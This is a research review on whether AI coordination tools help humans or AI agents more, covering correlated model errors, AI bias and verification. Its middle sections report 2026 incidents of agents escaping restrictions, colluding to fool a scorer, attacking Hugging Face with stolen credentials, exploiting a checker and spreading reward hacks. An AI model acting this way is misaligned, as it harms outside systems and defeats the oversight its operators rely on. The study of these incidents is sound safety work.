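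The argument that coordination tools help divided humans more than unified AI agents depends on the tools being neutral equipment that both sides can use. It faces a serious problem if the tools are themselves AIs, because humans then benefit only as long as those AIs are loyal to them or too limited to do much harm.

The intermediary's owner could also abuse it. *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that the leaders of AI projects could build systems that are secretly loyal to them. A company that supplied such systems as mediators to several governments could learn each government's negotiating limits, or block a treaty that would restrict the company.

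### Checking new models with old ones

One of Forethought's authors agreed with the first reader that these risks are significant, but was currently more concerned about people manipulating the intermediaries. The author argued that many of the tools could run on models not much stronger than those available in April 2026, while effective scheming would require much more capable models. Humans might therefore be able to keep using older models as intermediaries after much more capable ones exist. Operators could also run an old, cheap model alongside a new one and investigate when the two disagree. The author added that serious misalignment would still be a problem if nobody were looking for it.

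This check should catch some clumsy manipulation, but how much it catches depends on how often the old model is right when the new one is wrong. Suppose a new AI arbitrator gives yes-or-no rulings in 1,000 disputes and gets 50 wrong. An old model gets 200 wrong, including 30 of those 50. Investigators who examine all 190 cases where the two models disagree will find 20 of the new model's mistakes, along with 170 false alarms, and will miss the 30 mistakes that both models made.

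There is evidence that models share many of their mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

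Kim and colleagues also used models to grade other models. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones, because a grader can't give credit for a correct answer to a question it gets wrong itself. An old model checking a much better one would therefore produce many false alarms. As the gap between them grew, investigators might start to ignore the warnings.

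These mistakes are unintentional, but a misaligned arbitrator could do worse. If it could identify the old model checking it, it could predict that model's answers and cheat only when the old model would agree with its ruling. Operators could make this harder by choosing the old model at random from a large collection and by sending some cases to human judges even when the models agree.

Using only old models as intermediaries would avoid some of these problems, but these models would have to deal with delegates that run on newer ones. A much more capable delegate might find arguments that mislead the intermediary. The proposal is therefore most useful for simple jobs with narrow rules, such as checking whether a deposit has arrived.

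### When intermediaries share the same errors

Intermediaries can fail together without being misaligned. If every mediator runs on the same model and that model handles a certain kind of dispute badly, mediations of those disputes are all likely to go wrong in the same way. One reader of Forethought's article raised this worry. The obvious response is to use models from different companies.

Using models from different companies may add less variety than it seems to. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forecast the answers to 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell exactly together. If the models' errors are about equally large, averaging three such forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only about 15%, compared with 67% if the errors were independent.

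Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because when something unlikely happens, all sensible forecasters are wrong in the same direction. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that researchers can find more or less excess agreement depending on what they count as independent and which models and questions they choose. So although the figure of 0.77 shows that hiring three companies doesn't guarantee three independent opinions, it doesn't measure how often three mediators would make the same mistake.

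A shared bias that favours AI would be especially worrying. *AI-AI Bias* (2024) reported that language models tend to choose products and papers described by a language model over those described by a person. Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed a later version of the study in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones between 77% and 95% of the time, while human judges chose them 36% of the time. Żatuchin found no sign that models favoured their own writing over other models' writing, although the study could have missed an effect smaller than about four percentage points. An AI checker from a different company would probably have the same preference, so comparing its choices with those of the AI it checks would not reveal the bias.

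*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) found that models also tend to favour AI as a subject. Changing only a job title to an AI-related one raised the models' salary estimates by about 10%. None of this shows that models are trying to help each other. But if governments asked a mediator with this bias how much authority to give AI systems, its answer might be slanted, and a second mediator might confirm it.

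Other studies do find that models favour their own family, which would matter if an arbitrator and one party's delegate ran on related models. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), four AI judges rated how other models handled customer complaints, and each favoured its own family most, though the effect was much smaller for GPT-5. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every AI judge in a medical test ranked its own answers more favourably than outside judges did. Telling the judges which model had written each answer slightly reduced this bias, so hiding the parties' identities from an arbitrator may not help much.

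These results may differ from Żatuchin's because the tasks were different. Żatuchin tested choices between human and AI descriptions of the same item, whereas the other studies compared answers or conversations that could differ in quality and approach. Parties can guard against both kinds of bias by testing an arbitrator on past disputes with known answers and by rejecting any arbitrator related to the other side's delegate.

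Real variety between models could still be very valuable. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) studies a person who consults several AIs, each misaligned in a different way. It shows that competition between the AIs can serve the person well if the person's goals are close to some weighted mixture of the AIs' goals. For example, a government that cares equally about security and prosperity could use one AI adviser that cares only about security and another that cares only about prosperity. But if both advisers also wanted AIs to have more power than the government wanted them to have, no mixture of their goals would match the government's. The result also depends on the AIs competing, so it offers little protection against AIs that act as one.

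People who share an adviser can end up coordinating without intending to. Goodwin's *Antitrust Authorities Rethink Coordination for the Digital Age* (2025) reports that competition regulators are examining companies that rely on the same platforms, data and algorithmic advice, because doing so might lead to unintended collusion.

### Who gets the tools first

In the simple model, an early start helps humans most if the AIs are still divided. In the earlier example, both sides lose half of their resources to coordination problems, and a tool cuts those losses by 40%. If only humans have the tool, their share of influence rises from 60% to 68%. If only the AIs have it, the human share falls to 52%. The share returns to 60% once both sides have the tool. If the AIs are already united, the tool raises the human share from 44% to about 52%, whether or not the AIs have it too. In that case, humans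 need the tool soon but have little reason to keep it from the AIs.

A temporary lead is valuable only if humans use it to set up something that lasts. They could post bonds against betrayal, place inspectors in data centres or agree on who may use secret contracts. They could also find weaknesses in the intermediaries while AIs were less able to exploit them, and bind themselves to resist threats before any AI entered a commitment race.

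The groups that most need to cooperate may not be the first to adopt the tools. Forethought expects businesses to pay for faster negotiation and arbitration, while governments and the wider public move more slowly. It also expects diplomats to adopt the tools later than companies, even though the stakes in diplomacy may be higher. Some of the tools could need a lot of computing power, which would favour wealthy users.

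A small experiment suggests what unequal access could look like. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bought and sold personal belongings for 69 of the company's employees. In two of the four versions of the market, the company randomly gave each person either its strongest model at the time or a much smaller one. On average, the stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more and bought it for $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. People with the weaker model did not seem to notice. They rated their deals as just as fair, and of the 28 people who had the stronger model in one version and the weaker model in the other, 11 preferred the weaker model's results.

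Other tests support the same conclusion. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more than buyers whose agents were as strong as the seller's. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two possible remedies: giving everyone a basic level of service and matching agents only with others of similar ability. It describes both as likely to be difficult. Matching would be particularly hard between governments, since a country can't choose to negotiate only with rivals that have equally good AI.

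Honest tools may also put their first users at a disadvantage. A reader of Forethought's article pointed out that someone whose AI delegate always tells the truth could lose out to a person who exaggerates or breaks promises. A co-author replied that an honest delegate could still keep information private. It could also build a reputation for honesty, which is harder for an individual who makes fewer deals. That reputation takes time to build, so the earliest users might need another reason to accept the risk.

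Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *AI tools for existential security*, recommend developing abilities that reduce risk before the matching abilities that create it. Commercial demand may reverse this order, bringing private negotiation and automatic contracts well before confidential monitoring. Researchers at Forethought therefore want governments and philanthropists to pay for monitoring and oversight tools, which are expensive to build and whose benefits are spread too widely for any one customer to fund them.

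## How unified AI agents are in practice

In the simple model, whether humans should want a tool that strongly favours AIs depends on how united the AIs already are. Incidents and experiments from 2025 and 2026 give some evidence of how united current AI agents are. These agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction.

This evidence of communication and imitation is not enough to establish that AI agents have a lasting shared goal, one they would keep pursuing in new tasks and with new partners. Agents that communicate may still have different goals, and agents may stop imitating each other when they can no longer see an example to copy. The case that coordination tools favour humans depends on AIs having a lasting shared goal.

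### Agents that found ways to talk

In mid-June 2026, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's left about 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki. Jack Clark reports in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 472* that the agents had to look things up online and were supposed to read web pages without writing on them. They got around this limit and used the wiki to ask for answers, pool results and share ways of avoiding their restrictions. Activity on the wiki fell sharply a day after OpenAI found out.

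These agents could communicate, but they mainly used the wiki to complete their own tasks, so they were at most a loose alliance. Clark's account gives no evidence of a goal that lasted beyond the tasks, and agents from one company may not be copies of the same model.

A more serious incident followed in July, when OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one particular flaw. Its makers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are unintentionally impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened from the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research.

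Researchers found that about 1,200 agents got around the barriers OpenAI had put between them and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

The agents were trying to pass tasks they could not solve. They soon worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed that an automatic scorer would check the record of their work and fail anyone who had cheated. They spent much of their joint effort looking for ways to fool this scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about it. OpenAI used no such check, so the agents could have got full marks just by submitting the answers.

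### How the agents divided the work

The main message board began when one agent asked for ideas about an impossible task. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted almost 1,200 messages. The next morning, an agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget introduced itself, and the first agent gave it a file of notes so it could take over the research.

The successor decided to delegate, and at first it sent about 20% of all assignments on the board. Its share had fallen to about 5% by July 11, when other agents were directing the attack on Hugging Face. The agents it assigned work to often passed parts of that work to others. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to the successor. So the group had influential organisers, but no single agent controlled it.

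The agents also developed rules for sharing equipment. An agent could claim a job, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. One team relied on a file that only one agent was supposed to replace. The file disappeared and its owner stopped responding. A teammate with a spare copy looked at how others had handled a similar problem, then announced a countdown to uploading the copy. Nobody objected, so it went ahead, and the owner later returned and thanked it.

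The rules often failed. One agent invited vetoes on a risky plan but waited only about 40 seconds before going ahead. Another asked everyone to hold off, then found that someone had overwritten its work, and could not tell whether they had been careless or hostile.

In Coase's terms, these agents needed very little effort to find partners once the board existed, and they had little to bargain over because one agent's success took nothing away from another. But checking was patchy, and they had almost no way to enforce a rule against an agent that ignored it.

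### Doubts about who was speaking

Anyone on the board could post under any name. On July 13 one agent accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted response, and a different agent worried that someone might do the same on purpose. Several agents then started signing their messages cryptographically, which let readers check that a series of messages came from the same sender. By the end of that day, at least 19 agents had set up signatures and together sent 429 signed messages.

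The signatures gave limited protection. They could show that a sender was the first to claim a name, but not that the sender had a right to it. At least one agent also acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

These agents built themselves a simple verification tool, the signature, within a week of meeting. That is some evidence that AIs can benefit from such tools even when most of them are copies of one model. But the first impersonation was an accident, so the agents needed signatures partly to avoid confusion, which could arise even in a group that agreed on everything. A unified actor made up of hundreds of agents may therefore have more difficulty coordinating internally than the argument for human advantage assumes.

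### Agents that gave up their own runs

Some of the group's experiments required an agent to risk failing its own task. The main coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and tried to persuade them to volunteer. One agent promised to take part and then tried to delay for two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its word, arguing that its score was already lost and that the results would help hundreds of others. The reluctant agent wrote that its gut was against the idea, but it appears to have gone ahead.

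An agent with a very large budget left also worried about wasting its chance. Others told it to make the sacrifice, and it agreed after reasoning that its prospects were probably close to zero. An earlier volunteer had announced a test that might crash its system, then never posted again. The others concluded that the damage was permanent and warned against repeating the test.

Many of the agents that made these sacrifices may have had little to lose. Agents that had seen an answer by improper means believed that the scorer would fail them whatever they did next. An agent that gives itself a 2% chance of passing loses almost nothing by quitting, so its decision to quit is much weaker evidence of loyalty than the same decision by an agent with a 60% chance. The agent that had first proposed one kind of experiment on the scorer prepared to run it, then called it off minutes before submitting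 its work because it thought the risk to its own task was too high for what the others might learn.

The evidence that agents are generally willing to help is better. Agents freely shared discoveries that did not improve their own scores, and some spent time on other agents' problems. Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of agents benefiting from the board without contributing. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained the agents to collaborate in some situations, which might explain part of this willingness.

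### Agents that refused

Once the attack on Hugging Face was under way, more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined it. Many noted that the attack was outside their task, and some asked themselves whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part.

The investigators describe one agent that refused outright after deciding that another agent's activity was malicious. A second agent declined to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. In another case, an agent asked for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, but dropped the plan after another agent vetoed it as an attempt to manipulate a real person.

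No agent in the transcripts tried to alert a human. The investigators found only three to six that considered it, and some agents posted their concerns on the message board instead. Plans to reward AIs for reporting on each other need agents that think of humans as someone to report to. However, nobody had offered these agents a reward, and some saw no easy way to reach a person.

### What held the group together

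About 95% of the agents were copies of one unreleased OpenAI model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, also from OpenAI. The incident is therefore mainly evidence about unity among copies, and provides little about whether AIs from rival developers would trust each other.

The agents' motives suggest that they joined the attack in large part because they faced the same problem. The investigators had AI systems label the reasons of 100 agents from the hour when the most agents joined. Of these, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 were looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 21 mentioned helping their peers or strengthening the group. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators did not have time to check the labels in detail.

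The project outlasted its members. Agents whose runs were ending left notes for others, and a later wave of agents found the board after July 13 and began signing messages too. But the goal they passed on was to beat a particular evaluation. The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have kept cooperating after passing the evaluation, or done something more harmful.

The account also depends heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the three investigators used to search and summarise far more material than they could read. They caught it making mistakes and warn that it may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them.

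### One model in opposing camps

Copies of one model can also turn against each other. Clark describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind gave 71 mathematics problems to 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, and told them not to cheat. The agents had a public message board, private messages and a shared library that displayed every accepted solution.

After about an hour, the agents had correctly solved 37 problems. One agent then found a flaw in the automatic checker, and its trick for exploiting the flaw appeared in the library, where others could copy it. Over the next 27 minutes, the group used the trick to get the remaining 34 problems marked as solved.

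The researchers classed 9% of the agents as exploiters, which used the flaw despite their instructions, and 5% as converts, which hesitated before joining in. Another 24% were whistleblowers, which refused to cheat and tried to raise the alarm. The other 62% never noticed what was happening. One whistleblower stopped working in protest, and another demanded that the organisers revoke the cheats' credit and reopen the problems.

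The 24 whistleblowers outnumbered the 14 agents that cheated but could not stop them. Nobody monitored the complaints channel during the experiment, and the agents had no way to dispute a solution or remove it from the library. An agent could cheat alone, but stopping the cheating required a decision that the whole group would respect. The honest agents were in much the same position as a divided human coalition, and a tool for challenging false results might have helped them.

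Competition seems to have contributed to the cheating. Once an agent had submitted an accepted solution, the problem disappeared from the list, so honest agents kept losing work to cheats. Some of the agents that switched to cheating did so for this reason. On the OpenAI message board, by contrast, no agent lost anything when another passed, which may help explain why cooperation came more easily there. The models and temptations also differed, so the two cases do not isolate the effect of competition.

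### How cheating spreads without a common plan

Imitation can make agents look more united than they are. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to see how cheating spreads between them. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade agents to write code just to pass a test and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

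In Vaid's experiment, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid also put agents in teams with a shared record that showed their teammates' code and whether each piece had been accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. Most of this increase came from one sentence telling agents that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents that later saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

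Rejecting a cheat did not fully stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record also cheated. Vaid suggests that a rejected cheat still shows other agents a method that works, though without the permission that acceptance implies.

The agents did not seem to need persuading to cheat. When the cheat's author recommended it in the team chat, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 without the message. A warning from an honest agent reduced the number to 18. In another experiment, warnings were much less effective if they came after the record had marked the cheat as accepted. In that case 82% of agents cheated, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

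Vaid also tested whether the habit would last. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to a second problem with an empty record, and 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. When a fresh copy of the model took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Most of the effect therefore depended on what was in the conversation, not on a goal that one copy handed on to the next.

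Larger groups produced a similar result. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheat in each network, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. The share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. On the next problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

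About 80% of the agents in the study were copies of one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The other OpenAI models tested and two small open models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw one. A mixed group of models might therefore include some that don't copy cheats. This difference between companies may not be fixed, because Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

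The experiments all used programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. They provide strong evidence that agents imitate each other in this setting. But none of the agents had to trust a partner or give anything up, so the results provide little evidence about whether AIs could keep an agreement.

### Agents that can read each other's plans

A better test of coordination technology is to give the tools to agents with conflicting interests. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did this by having AI agents write programs to play against each other and letting each agent read its opponent's last program before writing a new one. All the agents ran on one model, Kimi K2, but their instructions differed. Some had to maximise their own score, some had to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some could deceive their opponent when it helped.

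The copies behaved quite differently under these instructions. Only those told to deceive often used feints, but they did not score much better than their opponents. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first round. After that, the agents relied more on what had happened in earlier rounds, as people do, since they can't read each other's minds.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated populations in which the more successful kinds of agent became more common. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive agents could take over, depending on the starting mix. In a coin-collecting game on a grid, the agents that simply maximised their own score replaced both other kinds. Being able to read each other's code did not guarantee cooperation, even between copies of one model. All the agents had this ability, so the experiment does not show how they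 would have behaved without it.

Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, used strategies written in ordinary language instead of code. One player holds a sum of money, and a language model reads both players' strategies to determine whether the holder's strategy requires splitting the money equally or keeping it all. The most successful strategies split the money with players that would also split it and kept it all from those that would not. Strategies that always split the money or always kept it did worse.

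A player gained about as much from receiving half the money once as it lost by sharing five times, yet two of the cooperative strategies refused to share with each other. One punished players that shared with selfish ones, while the other punished any player that would take from one that always shared. Each could read the other's rule accurately but still treated it as grounds for punishment. This resembles the clash between two definitions of fairness in a commitment race, and better verification would not resolve it.

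Glass's tournament compares strategies that people might give to AIs. It does not test what AIs would choose for themselves, or how the same strategies would do if they were secret.

### Agents with contracts and mediators

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the same agents with and without several coordination tools. It paired models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba, including two versions of one Google model, in every combination. The agents played four games in which everyone does better if all cooperate but each player is tempted to cheat. The researchers told every agent to maximise its own points.

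In one condition the agents could make contracts. Each proposed payments that would depend on how the players acted. The agents voted on the proposals, then decided whether to accept the winner. In the study's prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get 2 points each, and two who cheat get 1 each. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose the players accept a contract that makes anyone who cheats pay the other player 2 points. Cheating a cooperator then earns 1 point instead of 3, and cooperating with a cheat earns 2 instead of 0, so each player does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

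In another condition, the agents could let a mediator with a published plan decide for them. Under a simple plan, the mediator cooperates for both players if both use it, and cheats on behalf of a player who uses it alone. In other conditions, agents played repeatedly with the same partner or saw how a new partner had behaved before.

The table gives the agents' average score on a scale from 0% (everyone cheats) to 100% (everyone cooperates). The last column comes from a simulation in which models that scored well became more common.

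| Condition | Average score | Score after successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with partners' full history | 23% | Not calculated |
| Reputation, with partners' own actions only | 32% | Not calculated |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Without a tool, the newer models cheated almost every time. With contracts, they captured most of the possible gains, even though they came from different companies and each was trying to maximise its own score. This is direct evidence that coordination tools can help AIs with different goals form an alliance. It also shows how divided such AIs can be without the tools, at least when told to be selfish.

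The agents did not share the gains evenly. Under contracts, Google's model without a reasoning step scored 114%, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, because other players paid it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 56%, and Tewolde and colleagues thought it was sometimes too nice. The older GPT-4o scored 45%. AIs that are better at writing contracts might therefore gain at the expense of other AIs as well as humans.

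The simple model can roughly show how such an improvement could affect influence. Suppose AIs lose 93% of their resources to coordination problems without contracts and 20% with them, while humans lose half of theirs in both cases. If humans start with 60% of all resources, contracts reduce their share of influence from 91% to 48%. If contracts also reduce human losses by the same proportion, the human share still falls, to 63%. Points in a game are not the same as resources in the world, so these figures only illustrate how much a very divided group of AIs could gain.

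The agents in *CoopEval* also had an advantage that real rivals often lack, because the researchers' software carried out every contract automatically. AIs outside a laboratory would first have to find an enforcer they all trusted.

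## How far the tools reduce the costs of human cooperation

The examples in which humans gained influence assumed that a tool could cut their coordination losses by 20% or 40%. Nobody has measured how much real tools would cut them. Most of the proposed tools address losses from bargaining and checking, and economic theory, small trials and the history of arms control give a rough idea of how far those two could fall.

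### A limit on private bargaining

Even an honest mediator can't secure every worthwhile deal. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983), the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved this for a seller and a buyer who each keep secret what an item is worth to them. If either can walk away, nobody else adds money, and neither knows in advance whether a trade would benefit both, no set of rules can make them trade in every case where both would gain.

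Suppose the seller and the buyer each value the item at somewhere between 0 and 1 million dollars, with every value equally likely and the two values independent. If the seller's value is $0.5 million and the buyer's is $0.8 million, any price in between suits both. But the seller gains by pretending to value the item more, and the buyer by pretending to value it less. If both exaggerate enough, they miss the deal.

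A mediator could remove the temptation by charging the buyer the seller's stated value and paying the seller the buyer's stated value. Neither side's answer would then affect its own price. But in this case the buyer would pay 0.5 and the seller would receive 0.8, so the mediator would have to supply the other 0.3, which is the entire gain from the trade.

A mediator without money has to give up some deals instead. The best possible rule in this example allows a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. To see what this costs, call the difference between the two values *g*. Positive differences have a probability density of 1 − *g*, so trading in every worthwhile case would create an average gain of

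∫₀¹ *g*(1 − *g*) d*g* = 1/6

The best rule leaves out differences below 1/4, so it creates

∫ from 1/4 to 1 of *g*(1 − *g*) d*g* = 9/64

This is about 84% of the possible gain. The rule misses 44% of the worthwhile deals, but they are the least valuable ones.

Sealed bids can achieve this result. The buyer and seller each write down a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high. In one equilibrium, a buyer with value *v* offers 2*v*/3 + 1/12, and a seller with value *s* asks for 2*s*/3 + 1/4. A buyer who values the item at 0.6 therefore offers about 0.48, and a seller who values it at 0.5 asks for about 0.58, so they don't trade even though both would have gained.

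The 16% loss is specific to this example. If everyone knew that the buyer's value was at least 0.6 and the seller's was at most 0.4, they could always trade at a fixed price of 0.5 and nothing would be lost. Verification tools can therefore help with bargaining by reducing each side's uncertainty about the other. For example, if an auditor can confirm roughly how far ahead an AI developer is, the developer has less room to exaggerate how much it would lose from a pause.

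In the simple model of influence, if humans lost only 16% of their resources and the AIs lost 5%, the human share of influence would be 57%, compared with 44% in the original example without the tools. The theorem implies that the cohesion gap can't close completely, but most of it could.

### An advantage for AIs that can inspect each other

Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem applies equally to AIs that keep their values secret. The AIs that used contracts so well in *CoopEval* did not face this limit, because they were told the payoffs of every game.

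If two AIs could inspect each other's networks and measure how much each valued something, neither could misreport that value and the limit would no longer apply. This would be an advantage over humans, since no government can let a rival inspect its leaders' minds. A government could send an AI delegate whose instructions the rival could read, but the government could still lie to the delegate about what it would accept.

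AIs might find ways to cheat too. An AI that expected an inspection could build a delegate that really valued the disputed resource more than its creator did. Inspectors would then have to check the delegate's origin as well as its goals. The advantage therefore depends on AIs being able to verify each other's history and goals, which nobody has shown they can do.

### Trials of AI mediation and negotiation

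*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known trial of AI mediation, which tested a Google DeepMind system called the Habermas Machine. Small groups of people in the United Kingdom wrote their private opinions on a divisive political question. One language model drafted possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The members then judged the leading drafts and criticised the winner, and the system revised it in response.

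The research involved 5,734 participants. In a direct comparison, they preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups tended to be less divided afterwards. But the participants had little reason to lie about their opinions, and agreeing to a statement did not commit them to anything. The results show that AI can help people find wording they agree on, which is only part of what rival states would need to cooperate.

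Konya, Thorburn and colleagues tested similar methods on a much harder conflict in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground Between Israeli and Palestinian Peacebuilders* (2025). Between April and July 2024, about 138 peacebuilders from both sides joined repeated rounds of discussion. Language models helped draft joint statements, and a ranking method favoured those with support on both sides. The final statements included demands to world leaders, and each statement had the agreement of at least 84% of participants on each side.

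The conflict was real and the stakes were very high, but the participants already worked for peace and could not commit a government or an armed group to anything. The trial is good evidence that AI can help people who want an agreement work out what they agree on, but it provides much less evidence about people who would rather win than reach an agreement.

Researchers have tested AI negotiators in cases where the two sides' interests conflict. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues held an international competition in which people wrote instructions for AI agents, then ran more than 180,000 negotiations between the agents. Warm agents generally did better, while dominant ones were especially good at claiming a larger share. Some entrants used prompt injection, putting instructions in a message to manipulate the AI that reads it. A government that let an AI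 negotiate for it would have to defend against this.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* used real belongings and money, but the participants were colleagues trading cheap items. None of these four trials involved rivals who could make binding decisions and had a lot to lose. The trials support the claim that AI makes it easier to find and draft agreements, but they don't show how much it would reduce the bargaining losses of hostile states.

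### Why inspections can put a country in danger

Checking has a much longer record. States seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though building them is so expensive. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go wherever they liked.

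Their explanation is that the same inspections can help an enemy plan an attack. Under any agreement, inspections must reveal enough to make cheating unattractive, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both requirements.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Country B would gain 30 units by arming in secret but lose 20 if it were caught, so inspectors need at least a 60% chance of catching it to deter it. Country A gets 25 units from keeping the agreement. Attacking B without information from inspections would be worth only 5 units to A, but every 10 percentage points of detection also gives A military secrets that make an attack worth 4 units more.

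Inspections thorough enough to have more than a 50% chance of catching B also leak enough secrets that A does better by attacking. B can't safely allow a detection rate above 50%, but A needs at least 60% to trust B, so they make no agreement. If a privacy tool halves the value of the leaked secrets, attacking is never better for A than keeping the agreement, so any detection rate of 60% or more works.

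Coe and Vaynman prove a general version of this result. In their model, if inspections reveal nothing that helps the inspecting state in a conflict, the two sides can always reach an agreement, however tempting it is to cheat. Inspectors could expose cheating immediately, and the other side could then respond exactly as it would have without an agreement, so signing one would not put it at a military disadvantage. A good enough privacy tool could therefore have a large effect on the cohesion gap.

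Their historical cases suggest that the problem is common:

- After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections even though it had suspended its programmes by 1996. Its leaders believed that the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow them. The remaining doubt about Iraq's weapons contributed to the war in 2003.
- Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses, while France refused to rely on German promises without them. The most successful agreement of the period limited large warships, which spies could count without any inspections.
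- During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor from outside. The first strategic arms agreement, SALT I, became possible as confidence in such monitoring grew. They accepted inspections under the later treaty on intermediate-range missiles, when the risk of exposing other secrets seemed smaller.

The Cold War cases are some of the best evidence that verification can make rivals more willing to cooperate. The arms races in all three settings accounted for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. But the dangers of inspection may not have caused all of that spending, and Coe and Vaynman's model treats each state as a single decision-maker.

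Their account also suggests which AI activities would be easiest to limit. Making nuclear material takes a few large, slow facilities, so inspecting them exposes fewer secrets than searching military bases for warheads. Daley places AI data centres between missile silos and biotechnology plants. Silos are easy to see and have one purpose, while the same tank in a biotechnology plant could make beer, vaccines or weapons. A data centre is easy to spot because it is large and uses a lot of power, but its chips may serve customers one day and an intelligence agency the next.

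### Checking a data centre without reading its data

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes attaching a network tap, a device that observes traffic, to every cable that carries information into or out of a data centre. The taps calculate a hash of the data, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the data. An auditor can later demand the original data behind a fingerprint and would notice if the operator substituted something else.

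*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* explains how to do this without giving the auditor business secrets or customers' messages. The operator keeps the data and sends the auditor only its fingerprints. The auditor then picks some records at random, and the operator enters them into a secure testing environment, which reports the result in a format both sides agreed on beforehand. With repeated calculations and cross-checks, the two sides don't have to trust the same chips.

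Random checks work well against large-scale cheating. If 1% of an operator's records are false, an auditor who tests 500 records at random has more than a 99% chance of finding at least one false record. If only one record in 10,000 is false, the chance falls to about 5%. But a few false records may not matter much, because training a large model in secret would normally require a lot of unreported computation.

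A cruder method, which reveals even less, is for inspectors to limit how fast chips can communicate. Chips usually have to exchange large amounts of data to train a model, but they can run a finished one with much less. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which such limits distinguished training from ordinary use, with only metadata about the chips' communication. Researchers are developing training methods that need less communication, so inspectors might have to tighten the limits over time.

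These tools are at an early stage. In mid-2026 the hardware company Amodo was building a pilot with network taps and one rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Another company, Lucid Computing, was running a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the tools and publishes its results, including failures. Although Amodo has a commercial interest in the field, it describes pilots and test sites rather than systems ready to monitor a country's data centres.

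### A treaty to prevent superintelligence

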